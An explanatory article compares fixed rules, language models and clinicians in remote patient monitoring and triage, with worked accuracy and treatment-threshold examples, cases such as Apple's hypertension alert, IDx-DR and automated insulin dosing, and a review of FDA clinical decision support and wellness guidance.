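# Dividing clinical decisions between fixed rules, language models and clinicians

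## What is the difference between a fixed rule and a model's judgement?

Health services increasingly monitor people with long-term illness using measurements the patients take at home, with a bathroom scale, a blood-pressure cuff, a finger clip that reads blood oxygen, or a watch. This is called remote patient monitoring. It produces far more readings than doctors and nurses can study one at a time, and most need no action, so software sorts them first. In many programmes the software applies fixed rules, which are decision procedures that people wrote down explicitly, such as "alert if oxygen saturation is below 90%". The 90% in that rule is a threshold, the value at which a measurement changes the decision.

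A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. After this training, it can summarise a patient's notes, answer questions about them and grade how urgent a reading is. It computes the grade using billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training, rather than following steps that someone wrote down. People loosely call the result the model's judgement.

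Many health-care systems use rules or yes/no tests to trigger care, limit language models to explaining and coaching, and send doubtful cases to a clinician. The usual defence, that rules are predictable and models are not, is partly true but conflates several largely unrelated properties.

### From MYCIN to language models

Medical rules have existed as software for about fifty years. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe built at Stanford in the early 1970s, used about 600 rules to identify the bacteria causing severe infections and recommend an antibiotic. Specialists who assessed its prescriptions gave them an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. No hospital adopted it, largely because a physician had to type everything about the patient into a stand-alone machine.

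Later researchers tried to write rules that could run alongside ordinary clinical work. The Arden Syntax is a language for single decisions. Each module holds the context in which a rule becomes relevant, the conditions that activate it and the action that follows (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006, *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*). *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) credits the cognitive scientist John Fox with PROforma, a language for care that unfolds over weeks. PROforma breaks a guideline into enquiries (get a value), decisions (choose among candidates), actions (ask somebody to do something) and plans that group the others.

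Sutton and colleagues used PROforma to let pharmacists monitor blood pressure. Their software advised on when to measure again, when to refer a patient urgently and when to change the medication, but if a patient needed a second drug, the general practitioner chose it. The software could in principle have made that choice, but the developers left it to the doctors because they expected this to increase confidence in the system.

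Writing such rules was slow because it meant extracting them from experts. Language models made that work unnecessary, but nobody can read the rules back out of their parameters. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract facts from the record and ordinary code to execute the guideline.

### Four properties that vary independently

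One difference is where the logic comes from: people write it or training produces it. A rule that compares oxygen saturation with 90 is written. A neural network that detects an irregular heartbeat, after training on thousands of labelled heart traces, is learned. Some cases are mixed. For example, a formula may flag any reading more than three standard deviations from the patient's own average over the past 30 days. The cut-off comes from data and shifts from week to week, but people wrote the formula and anyone can recompute its result.

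A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, correct or not. This does not depend on whether the system was written or learned. The heartbeat network was learned, but it will always give the same yes or no for the same trace as long as it is a locked model, meaning that its parameters do not change during use. A written rule can also be random by design, such as one that sends a randomly chosen one in twenty of a clinic's unflagged readings to a nurse as a check.

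A language model's output usually varies from run to run because the software around it draws each next word at random from the probable candidates. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *From Days to Minutes* by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 grade the urgency of 100 home readings five times each, at default settings and on a four-grade scale. All five grades matched for 83 readings. Most of them work at AnsibleHealth, the monitoring company whose own system they were testing. An operator can make the output largely repeatable by switching off the random draw and always taking the most probable word, as Lu and colleagues did in their experiments.

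Clinicians are not deterministic either. When the six doctors and nurse practitioners recruited by Kim and colleagues graded a reading again, they gave the same grade 75.8% of the time on average, and the least consistent of them did so only 55% of the time. Their consistency was not measured in exactly the same way as the model's, so the comparison does not prove that the model is steadier than people. But it is a reason to check how clinicians perform before rejecting a model for inconsistency alone.

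Outputs can also be yes or no, a grade on a scale, or free text, but the form does not reliably show whether a rule or a model produced them. Medly, a Canadian smartphone app for heart-failure patients, runs on written rules, and *Outcomes of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program* reports that those rules sort each patient into one of nine states. A language model can answer with just yes or no if instructed to.

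Last, a system may advise somebody or act on its own. Its operators choose how much it may do, and the way its logic was produced does not determine that choice. An implanted defibrillator applies rules about heart rhythm and delivers a shock without asking anyone. Medly falls in between. When a patient's weight rises past the threshold, the app tells them to take a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) that a doctor has already prescribed. The reasoning agent that Kim and colleagues tested changed nobody's care during the study, because they ran it on stored data.

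Anders, chief medical officer of the health-software vendor Medicomp Systems, makes a popular argument in *AI Can Predict. It Cannot Practice Medicine. That's an Architecture Problem*. He argues that clinical logic belongs in a deterministic layer and that language models should only communicate. His example is a drug-interaction alert, which must not appear one day and fail to appear the next. That is a good argument for repeatability, but not for preferring written logic to a locked model, which is just as repeatable. A rule with a badly chosen threshold will also repeat its mistake for every patient. A stronger case for written rules is probably that a clinician can read one, see which number caused the alert, and change it.

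### Five steps from reading to reply

A clinical workflow has at least five steps (measure, interpret, decide, act and explain), so asking whether software or a person "decides" is too coarse a question.

Devices and patients take the measurements, though a wearable may already contain a learned model, for example to tell sleep from waking. Interpreting means giving the number a meaning, such as "two kilograms above his usual weight, probably water". Written rules and locked models do most of the interpreting. Language models have been used for it only recently, but they have the advantage of being able to use free-text notes. Deciding, which clinicians call triage, means settling whether anyone must respond and how soon. Rules usually handle the clear cases and clinicians the rest. People still do almost all of the acting, which means changing a dose or arranging a visit. Health services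 have been most willing to use language models for explaining, alongside nurses and prewritten messages.

Two programmes that might both be called rule-based use rules differently in this sequence. *Evaluation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program Through a Microsimulation Model* describes Medly, in which a physician sets each patient's thresholds, the algorithm interprets the daily readings and prompts the patient, and a nurse coordinator reviews and answers the alerts. A rule in Medly can lead directly to a patient taking a pill. In the German trial TIM-HF2, which enrolled 1,571 heart-failure patients, the rules set only the order of review, according to *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation*. Nurses and physicians then went through the incoming data of every monitored patient.

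### One patient, seen three ways

A hypothetical 72-year-old man has heart failure, which means his heart pumps too weakly. When the condition worsens, his body retains water and he gains weight. His weight was steady until three days ago and has since risen by exactly 2 kg, in even steps. His oxygen saturation this morning is 91%, while most healthy people have 95% or more.

The result of a fixed rule depends on whose threshold it uses. *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* collects the weight rules of the European, Canadian and American guidelines. *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues, 2016) words the European rule slightly differently. *The role of non-invasive devices for the telemonitoring of heart failure patients* adds a rule common in home monitoring, 2 kg in 48 hours,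 and notes that it rests more on consensus than on clear clinical evidence. For oxygen saturation, Kim and colleagues used one threshold for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which low saturation is often normal for the patient, and another for everyone else. *Evaluation of a New Telemedicine System for Early Detection of Cardiac Instability* used a single threshold of 90%.

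| Written rule | Result for this patient |
|---|---|
| European guideline, one wording: 2 kg or more in 3 days | Alert |
| European guideline, other wording: more than 2 kg in 3 days | No alert |
| American guideline: more than 1.8 kg in a week | Patient cuts salt and water; alert only if the gain continues |
| Canadian guideline: more than 1.5–2 kg in 24 hours | No alert |
| Common monitoring rule: 2 kg in 48 hours | No alert |
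| Oxygen below 94%, patients without COPD | Alert |
| Oxygen below 88%, patients with COPD | No alert |
| Oxygen below 90%, all patients | No alert |

These rules are all deterministic, but together they give no single answer for him. None of them combines his weight with his oxygen, although a clinician would find the combination more worrying than either alone.

A language model can draw on more information than a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues tested a language-model agent, which chooses its own steps and calls tools to fetch records. For every reading, it made about ten calls on average to retrieve the patient's diagnoses, medications, recent encounters and earlier measurements. One of their cases resembles that of the invented man. An 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before. By the agent's estimate, she had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, and her oxygen saturation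 was 90%, below her usual range. A majority of three clinicians graded her weight reading "not an issue", but the agent graded it urgent, which meant contact within 24 hours. Two physicians who reviewed the disagreement favoured escalation, and one of them chose "emergency", though both could see the agent's reasoning as they graded.

The 72-year-old's gain is much smaller. A model might well grade him as urgent, or it might recommend a review within two weeks. Its choice could change between runs, because the agent's grades in the repeat test were least stable in the urgent category. Either way, the model would also write a paragraph of reasons, which a threshold does not.

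A nurse would probably phone the patient. She could ask whether he is sleeping on more pillows than last week, whether his ankles have swollen, whether he has skipped his diuretic or eaten a salty meal, and whether somebody has moved the scale. She might also ask him to warm his fingers and measure his oxygen again. Most of this information isn't recorded anywhere, so neither the rule nor the model has it until someone asks him.

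The nurse's next step depends on the programme. *Posthospitalization Follow-Up of Patients With Heart Failure Using eHealth Solutions* reviews programmes in which nurses could adjust the diuretic under a protocol, pass a case to a physician, or send a patient with severe signs to the emergency department. *Benefits of Interventional Telemonitoring on Survival and Unplanned Hospitalization* compares two groups with identical alert rules. Nurses in one group asked the patient to see a general practitioner, while nurses in the other contacted the cardiology team, which arranged an urgent consultation and usually adjusted the treatment.

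### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Comparing rules, models and clinicians requires a way to count their errors. Kim and colleagues had three clinicians grade each of 500 home readings and used the majority grade as the reference. After dropping the readings with no majority, they applied a set of fixed rules to the remaining 467.

| | Clinicians: act within 24 hours | Clinicians: no need to act that soon | Total |
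|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: flagged | 102 | 148 | 250 |
| Rules: not flagged | 2 | 215 | 217 |
| Total | 104 | 363 | 467 |

The system flagged 102 of the 104 cases that needed action, a sensitivity of 98.1%. It left unflagged 215 of the 363 cases that did not need action, a specificity of 59.2%. Of the 250 cases it flagged, 102 needed action, a positive predictive value of 40.8%. A nurse who worked through these alerts would find that about three in five needed no action.

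Positive predictive value depends heavily on what share of readings need prompt action. In this sample, 22% did. If only 20 of 1,000 readings needed it, the same rules, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag nearly all of those 20 along with about 400 others, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 5%.

All three measures also depend on what counts as "needing action". Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues followed 91 heart-failure patients for an average of ten months and checked whether weight alerts came in the two weeks before a hospital admission for worsening heart failure. The rule "more than 2 kg in 3 days" had a sensitivity of 13%, which corresponds to 2 of the 15 admissions with enough weight data. Its specificity was 87% and its positive predictive value was 0.9%, no better than alarms raised at random.

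This result differs from the 98.1% above partly because Kim and colleagues applied about two dozen rules, covering blood pressure and oxygen as well as weight, and any one of them could raise the flag. The rest of the difference probably comes from what each study compared the flags with. Kim and colleagues used the opinion of clinicians looking at the same reading, whereas Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues counted hospital admissions. If a doctor noticed a patient's weight gain and treated it in time to prevent an admission, the second method counts the flag as a false alarm.

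## Why are consequential decisions reduced to yes or no?

Weight, oxygen saturation and the probability of disease vary by degrees, but the output that triggers care is usually a yes or a no. There are four common reasons for building systems this way. An action either happens or it doesn't, so someone has to set a threshold. Researchers can check a yes or no against a reference diagnosis. Auditors can rerun a case and see whether the answer is the same. And when the answer is wrong, it is easier to settle who was responsible. These are good reasons, but some of them support something other than a binary output.

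### The treatment threshold

The argument from action has some mathematics behind it. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, assuming there is no further test to order. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The patient has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor treats or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each gets a number for how good it is for the patient:

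| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

If the probability of disease is p, treating gives pU1 + (1 − p)U2 on average, and not treating gives pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treating is therefore better when

p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2).

U1 − U3 is what a sick person gains from treatment, the net benefit B. U4 − U2 is what a healthy person loses by it, the net harm H. So the doctor should treat when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

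p > H / (H + B).

Suppose treatment benefits a sick person by 9 units and harms a healthy person by 1. The threshold above which treatment does more good than harm on average is then a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of disease. Among 100 patients who each have an 11% chance, treating everyone produces 11 × 9 = 99 units of benefit and 89 of harm. At 9%, it produces 81 units of benefit and 91 of harm. If the drug were three times as harmful to healthy people, the threshold would rise to 3/12, or 25%. A "yes" from such a rule means that the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, even if the patient is probably healthy. At 11%, 89 of the 100 people treated don't have the disease.

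The clinician, rather than the software, could use the formula to turn a probability into an action. A program could report "11%" and leave the clinician to compare that with the patient's threshold, which varies because H and B differ between people. Suppose a disease causes a stroke in 20% of untreated patients, and a drug halves that risk but causes serious bleeding in 2% of everyone who takes it. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, H is 2 percentage points, B is 10 − 2 = 8, and the threshold is 20%. The threshold is 10% for a patient who considers a bleed half as bad as a stroke, and 40% for one who considers it twice as bad. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this preference. A manufacturer that builds a single threshold into its product in effect chooses one ratio of harm to benefit for everybody.

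They also point out that the classic formula doesn't fit cases where the diagnosis is certain but it is unclear whether something bad will happen next. Much home monitoring is like this. For example, a patient may be known to have heart failure, but not whether he will soon need to go to hospital. The threshold then applies to the risk of the event, and equals the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. For the invented drug that is 2% / 0.5, so the doctor should prescribe it when the risk of stroke exceeds 4%. *Threshold analysis* (2017) generalises the classic formula to allow for the chance that treatment fails.

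### Apple's hypertension notification

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns wearers of possible high blood pressure without using a cuff. It runs in the background, like the watch's irregular-rhythm notifications, and Apple (2025) describes how it works. About every two hours, while the wearer is sitting still, an optical sensor records 60 seconds of the pulse at the wrist. A neural network reduces each recording to a set of features, and simpler models convert the features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold to decide whether to notify the wearer.

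Apple locked the model and then tested it on 1,863 people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who also measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day for 30 days. Of the 585 who turned out to have hypertension, 241 got a notification, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 who did not have it, 1,179 got no notification, a specificity of 92.3%. Sensitivity was low partly because Apple set the threshold to limit false alarms.

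The positive predictive value again varies with how common the condition is. For 1,000 wearers, Apple's figures give:

| | 10% have hypertension | 30% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 41 of 100 | 124 of 300 |
| False alerts | 69 of 900 | 54 of 700 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 70% |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 7% | 21% |

The 30% column is realistic for older wearers. *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England* found raised blood pressure in 27.7% of people over 40 who reported no diagnosis, using a somewhat higher cut-off than Apple's. For American adults under 30, the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports that an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47%, while not getting one lowers it to 10%. For those aged 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45%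 to 81%, while not getting one lowers it only to 34%.

An alert calls for some cuff readings, which cost little and harm almost nobody. H is tiny, so the treatment threshold must be low, surely well below 34%. A 65-year-old should therefore use a cuff whether or not the watch sends an alert. The alert may still help by prompting someone who would otherwise never have measured their blood pressure, but people who don't get one may feel reassured and skip a proper measurement. An editorial quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* makes a related objection: doctors expect a screening test to be good at ruling a disease out, and this one misses 59% of cases.

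Apple's results also show what happens close to a line. The company sorted participants by their average cuff readings, and counted anyone at or above 130/80 as having hypertension:

| Average home blood pressure | Got a notification | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Below 120, and below 80 | 46 of 970 (4.7%) | False alarm |
| 120 to below 130, and below 80 | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | False alarm |
| 130 to below 135, or 80 to below 85 | 90 of 304 (29.6%) | Correct alert |
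| 135 or more, or 85 or more | 151 of 281 (53.7%) | Correct alert |

The share of people who got a notification rises steadily with blood pressure, with no jump at 130. But a one-point difference in average pressure, from 129 to 130, changes a person's classification from healthy to ill. More than half of the false alarms went to people in the band just below 130, some of whom might well have welcomed the warning.

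This weakens the argument that a binary output can be validated against a reference. It can, but the reference is often a continuous measurement that somebody has also split at a threshold. The English study used a threshold of 135/85. At that threshold, the same watch notifications to the same 1,863 people have a sensitivity of 53.7% and a specificity of 88.1%.

### IDx-DR, a test with two answers

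The case for a binary output is stronger when each answer has an obvious next step. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, meaning that no clinician has to read the images. Staff at a primary-care practice photograph both retinas, and the software returns a result within the visit. According to *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a notice from the American College of Physicians (ACP), a positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". After a negative result, the instruction is to screen the patient again in 12 months.

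Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the trial ended. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of retinal thickness, which expert readers in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results. The readers' grades counted as positive if they showed level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or any diabetic swelling of the central retina.

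Of the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the reference grading, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for sensitivity reached down to 81.8%. The software detected everyone at level 43 or above. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed had retinopathy between levels 35 and 43, just above the threshold. The sensitivity figure alone doesn't show that most of the missed cases were among the least severe the software was meant to detect.

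Much of the trial's credibility comes from the locking, the independent readers and the targets fixed in advance. A yes-or-no output made the comparison simpler, but researchers could have tested a locked probability in much the same way.

The same is true of audits. Stored photographs run through the locked software should give the same result, whether it reports a yes or a percentage. The auditor needs the right version, since FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) shows that a later release went through its own clearance. New photographs of the same patient are a harder test. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes a study in which three operators using two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same answer, and the other person got nine negatives and one positive. This is impressive, but a yes-or-no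 output makes any system look steadier than it is. The underlying score could have shifted with every photograph, and the output would change only if the score crossed the threshold.

If the software reports "negative" for a patient with advanced retinopathy, the error is plainly the software's, whereas "12% likely" might be defensible. But the form of the output did not determine who is liable. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, and calls the arrangement exceptional. According to the FDA's summary, physicians should still review the results and advise patients about referral.

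IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS covering more than 1,200 patients. When systems have been compared on the same images, their performance has varied widely. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews a comparison of seven algorithms on the same American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In an English comparison of eight systems, sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the false alarm rate among people with no visible retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Some of this variation probably comes from the threshold each vendor chose for a positive result, which buyers cannot adjust if they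 see only positives and negatives.

An immediate answer gets more people examined. The same review describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered the AI test at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. But Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports low uptake in the United States, based on billing codes. Such tests can work smoothly in the primary-care practices that use them. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a programme in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and 27.2% of patients went on to an ophthalmologist.

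### A third output

An obvious way to keep a yes-or-no result from hiding uncertainty is to let the software abstain. IDx-DR already does this, returning "insufficient quality" when the photographs are too poor. In the trial, 33 people whom the Wisconsin readers could grade got this result, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among everyone else. The lack of a result is therefore not reassuring, and in its summary the FDA tells practices to retest such patients or refer them immediately.

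Pauker and Kassirer had already given the idea a formal basis in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They considered a doctor who can order a test first, and derived two thresholds instead of one. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. The range between them can be very wide. If the doctor in the earlier example, where B is 9 and H is 1, can order a harmless test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, testing is better than doing nothing once p × 0.9 × 9 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.1 × 1, which happens at about 1%. Treating at once is better than testing only above 50%. The single threshold of 10% becomes a range from about 1% to 50% in which it is best to test. In home monitoring, the test is often a nurse's phone call.

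A third output has its own drawbacks. Somebody has to deal with the abstentions, and there can be many. When a research team screened patients in Thailand, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician, and poor lighting was one of the problems. A third output also creates a second threshold that can separate near-identical patients, although the consequences are milder when one patient gets a phone call and the other gets nothing. And IDx-DR abstains only when the photograph is poor, so a sharp picture of a borderline eye still gets a yes or no.

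English researchers have evaluated a different arrangement, in which the software reads first and human graders check every positive and a random 10% of the negatives. A "yes" then means "a person should look", a decision with a much smaller H than treatment. Checking the negatives also gives the programme a running estimate of how many cases the software misses, which an abstaining system doesn't provide by itself.

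### Automated insulin delivery

Some software makes consequential decisions that are not yes or no, without a person approving each one. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little lets their glucose rise, and too much can make them lose consciousness. Many now wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and software calculates the dose from the sensor's readings.

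In December 2019 the FDA created a category for this software, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, which calculates insulin doses from glucose readings and commands the pump to deliver them. The first was Control-IQ. Another, SmartAdjust, runs on the Omnipod 5 pump and, according to the FDA, increases, decreases or pauses insulin based on current and predicted glucose. In February 2026 the agency cleared a Medtronic algorithm designed around predicted low glucose. The algorithm has no user interface, according to the description that accompanies FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). Any alarms reach the patient through the pump or a phone app.

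Yes-or-no rules govern who may use insulin-dosing software and when, but leave the dose free to vary within them. The Omnipod 5 has a manual mode in which the algorithm is off. When the iLet stops receiving sensor data, its software temporarily continues background insulin based on past needs and accepts fingerstick readings, and users are instructed to keep such periods as short as possible. Innolitics lists the people who should not use one cleared controller, including anyone who can't notice its alarms or stay in touch with a health-care provider. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* relays the agency's warnings about miscalculated or delayed doses, lost connections between devices and cyberattacks.

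A decision need not be binary for software to make it safely or for a regulator to approve it. Manufacturers can validate an insulin controller by measuring its users' glucose levels, and an auditor who has the stored readings and the right software version can recalculate a dose as easily as a yes-or-no decision. Letting software choose a dose from a continuous range is probably tolerable because it can correct errors quickly. If it gives slightly too much insulin, the next few sensor readings show glucose falling and it can cut back, usually before the patient comes to harm.

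The FDA's summary for IDx-DR contains a version of this argument for a slower disease. Retinopathy progresses over years, so next year's screening may catch what this year's missed. But a heart-failure patient can deteriorate within days. If a rule fails to flag his weight on a Friday and nobody looks again until Monday, the correction may come too late.

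## What does the law let a language model decide?

In the United States, software that watches that patient's weight over the weekend is probably a medical device, whether it runs on a fixed rule or a language model. American device law has no separate category for language models. The FDA asks what a program is for, who uses it, what data it analyses and how quickly someone must act on the result.

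The law defines a device broadly, as any instrument, machine or similar article for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that counts as a device can still be sold, as IDx-DR and the insulin controllers were, but their manufacturers first had to submit evidence to the FDA and must continue to meet its requirements for quality control and reporting problems. These requirements don't apply to software that is not a device, so a company building a clinical product on a language model will want to know early whether the product is a device.

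### The exemption for decision support

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device. One of them is clinical decision support, software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations. The act sets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them. The purpose of the software must be:

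1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health-care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
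4. to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A program that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. The government can also regulate an exempt program if, after a public comment period, it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

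The first criterion excludes most software that reads sensor data. The FDA takes "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Software that analyses a pattern counts as a device even if its advice is cautious. One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses only five successive intervals between heartbeats and recommends follow-up testing if the rhythm seems irregular.

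The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. Its examples seem to put the line for home monitoring somewhere between hourly and daily measurements. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements fails the first criterion. The FDA raises no objection under that criterion to software that predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. This second program is still a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

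The FDA justifies treating signals separately mostly by saying that it has regulated such products for many years. A better reason is probably that a nurse can judge a recommendation based on a blood pressure reading of 120/80, but can't check a neural network's interpretation of a pulse wave by looking at the wave.

The third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. The FDA's example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose. An American version of Medly would also fail this criterion, because it tells patients when to take a diuretic. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the law for some low-risk patient software, but the law still covers that software.

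The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it arrives at a recommendation, what data the developer relied on and how well the software performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its labelling states its purpose and summarises its performance, but the FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer kept the validation cases separate from the training cases, or which variables drove the recommendation.

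A language model can write a paragraph of reasons on request, but that may not satisfy the fourth criterion. The paragraph is more output from the same model, and it doesn't show the doctor what data the developer trained the model on. A company that licenses its model from another developer may not know either. The hybrid design that Lu and colleagues tested, in which a model extracts facts from the record and ordinary code applies the guideline, probably meets the criterion more easily. A doctor can compare the extracted facts with the record, and the guideline's conditions with the facts.

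Urgency alone is enough to make a program fail the fourth criterion. The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. The agency holds that people are more likely to follow bad advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them, when they have no time to consider other information. A program that detects possible stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it analyses only ordinary medical information.

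Several of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ in only one or two respects:

| Not a device, or FDA does not intend to enforce | Device under FDA oversight | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
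| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Input |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from diagnosis, age and preferences | Also analyses brain scans | Input |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements | Urgency and input |

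The last column does not include the method of computation. The guidance lists AI techniques, expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches that a developer may have to describe. A written rule that raised the sepsis alarm would be a device, just as a neural network would.

One product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA assesses the device functions. A monitoring company could therefore submit the rule that raises its alerts for FDA review and leave out a language model that summarises the record for the nurse, as long as the summary meets the four criteria. The law doesn't require this split, but makes it cheaper than asking the agency to review a language model that triages.

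### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA's current guidance is looser than the version it replaced. According to the agency's chronology, it issued drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in September 2022 and a new one on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a single, specific output instead of a list of options was a device (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). This gave developers a reason to add weaker options to the output even when one option was clearly best.

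The 2026 text drops that sentence. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that the software may still legally be a device but the agency does not plan to enforce the requirements. The change is somewhat confusing, as FDA Law Blog notes. Under the new text, software still fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output, yet the text also describes several programs that do this and that the agency does not plan to take action against.

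One of these recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another produces a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and may shorten it to a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The software has to judge in each case whether the alternatives are improbable enough to leave out, and the FDA gives no figure for this. The model has a threshold somewhere, but a doctor who sees only one diagnosis can't tell how close the second came to being included.

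The FDA also moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth. It states that it does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, and a program has to meet all four, so not much has changed for a company that wants a language model to decide which home readings need a nurse today. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) interprets the move as added flexibility, because urgency becomes a factor to weigh instead of an automatic exclusion, but the FDA's wording leaves less room than that.

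The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026). The article also reports that Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, promised not to obstruct tools that doctors find useful. A later commissioner could reverse the policy just as quickly, because guidance binds neither the agency nor the public.

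### Wearables and the wellness line

The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA extends this to low-risk wellness products generally, including hardware, and does not regulate them as devices. A public dispute over what counts as wellness began in July 2025, when the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, an American company that sells a fitness band, about a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure from sensor data. WHOOP maintained that the estimates were for wellness. The FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device that WHOOP had no authorisation to sell.

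Six months later the FDA issued *General Wellness* (2026). Its examples of acceptable products include a wrist-worn device that assesses activity and recovery and reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. This is very similar to what WHOOP was selling. The FDA now requires the blood-pressure values to have been validated, but it no longer regards reporting them as enough to make the product medical.

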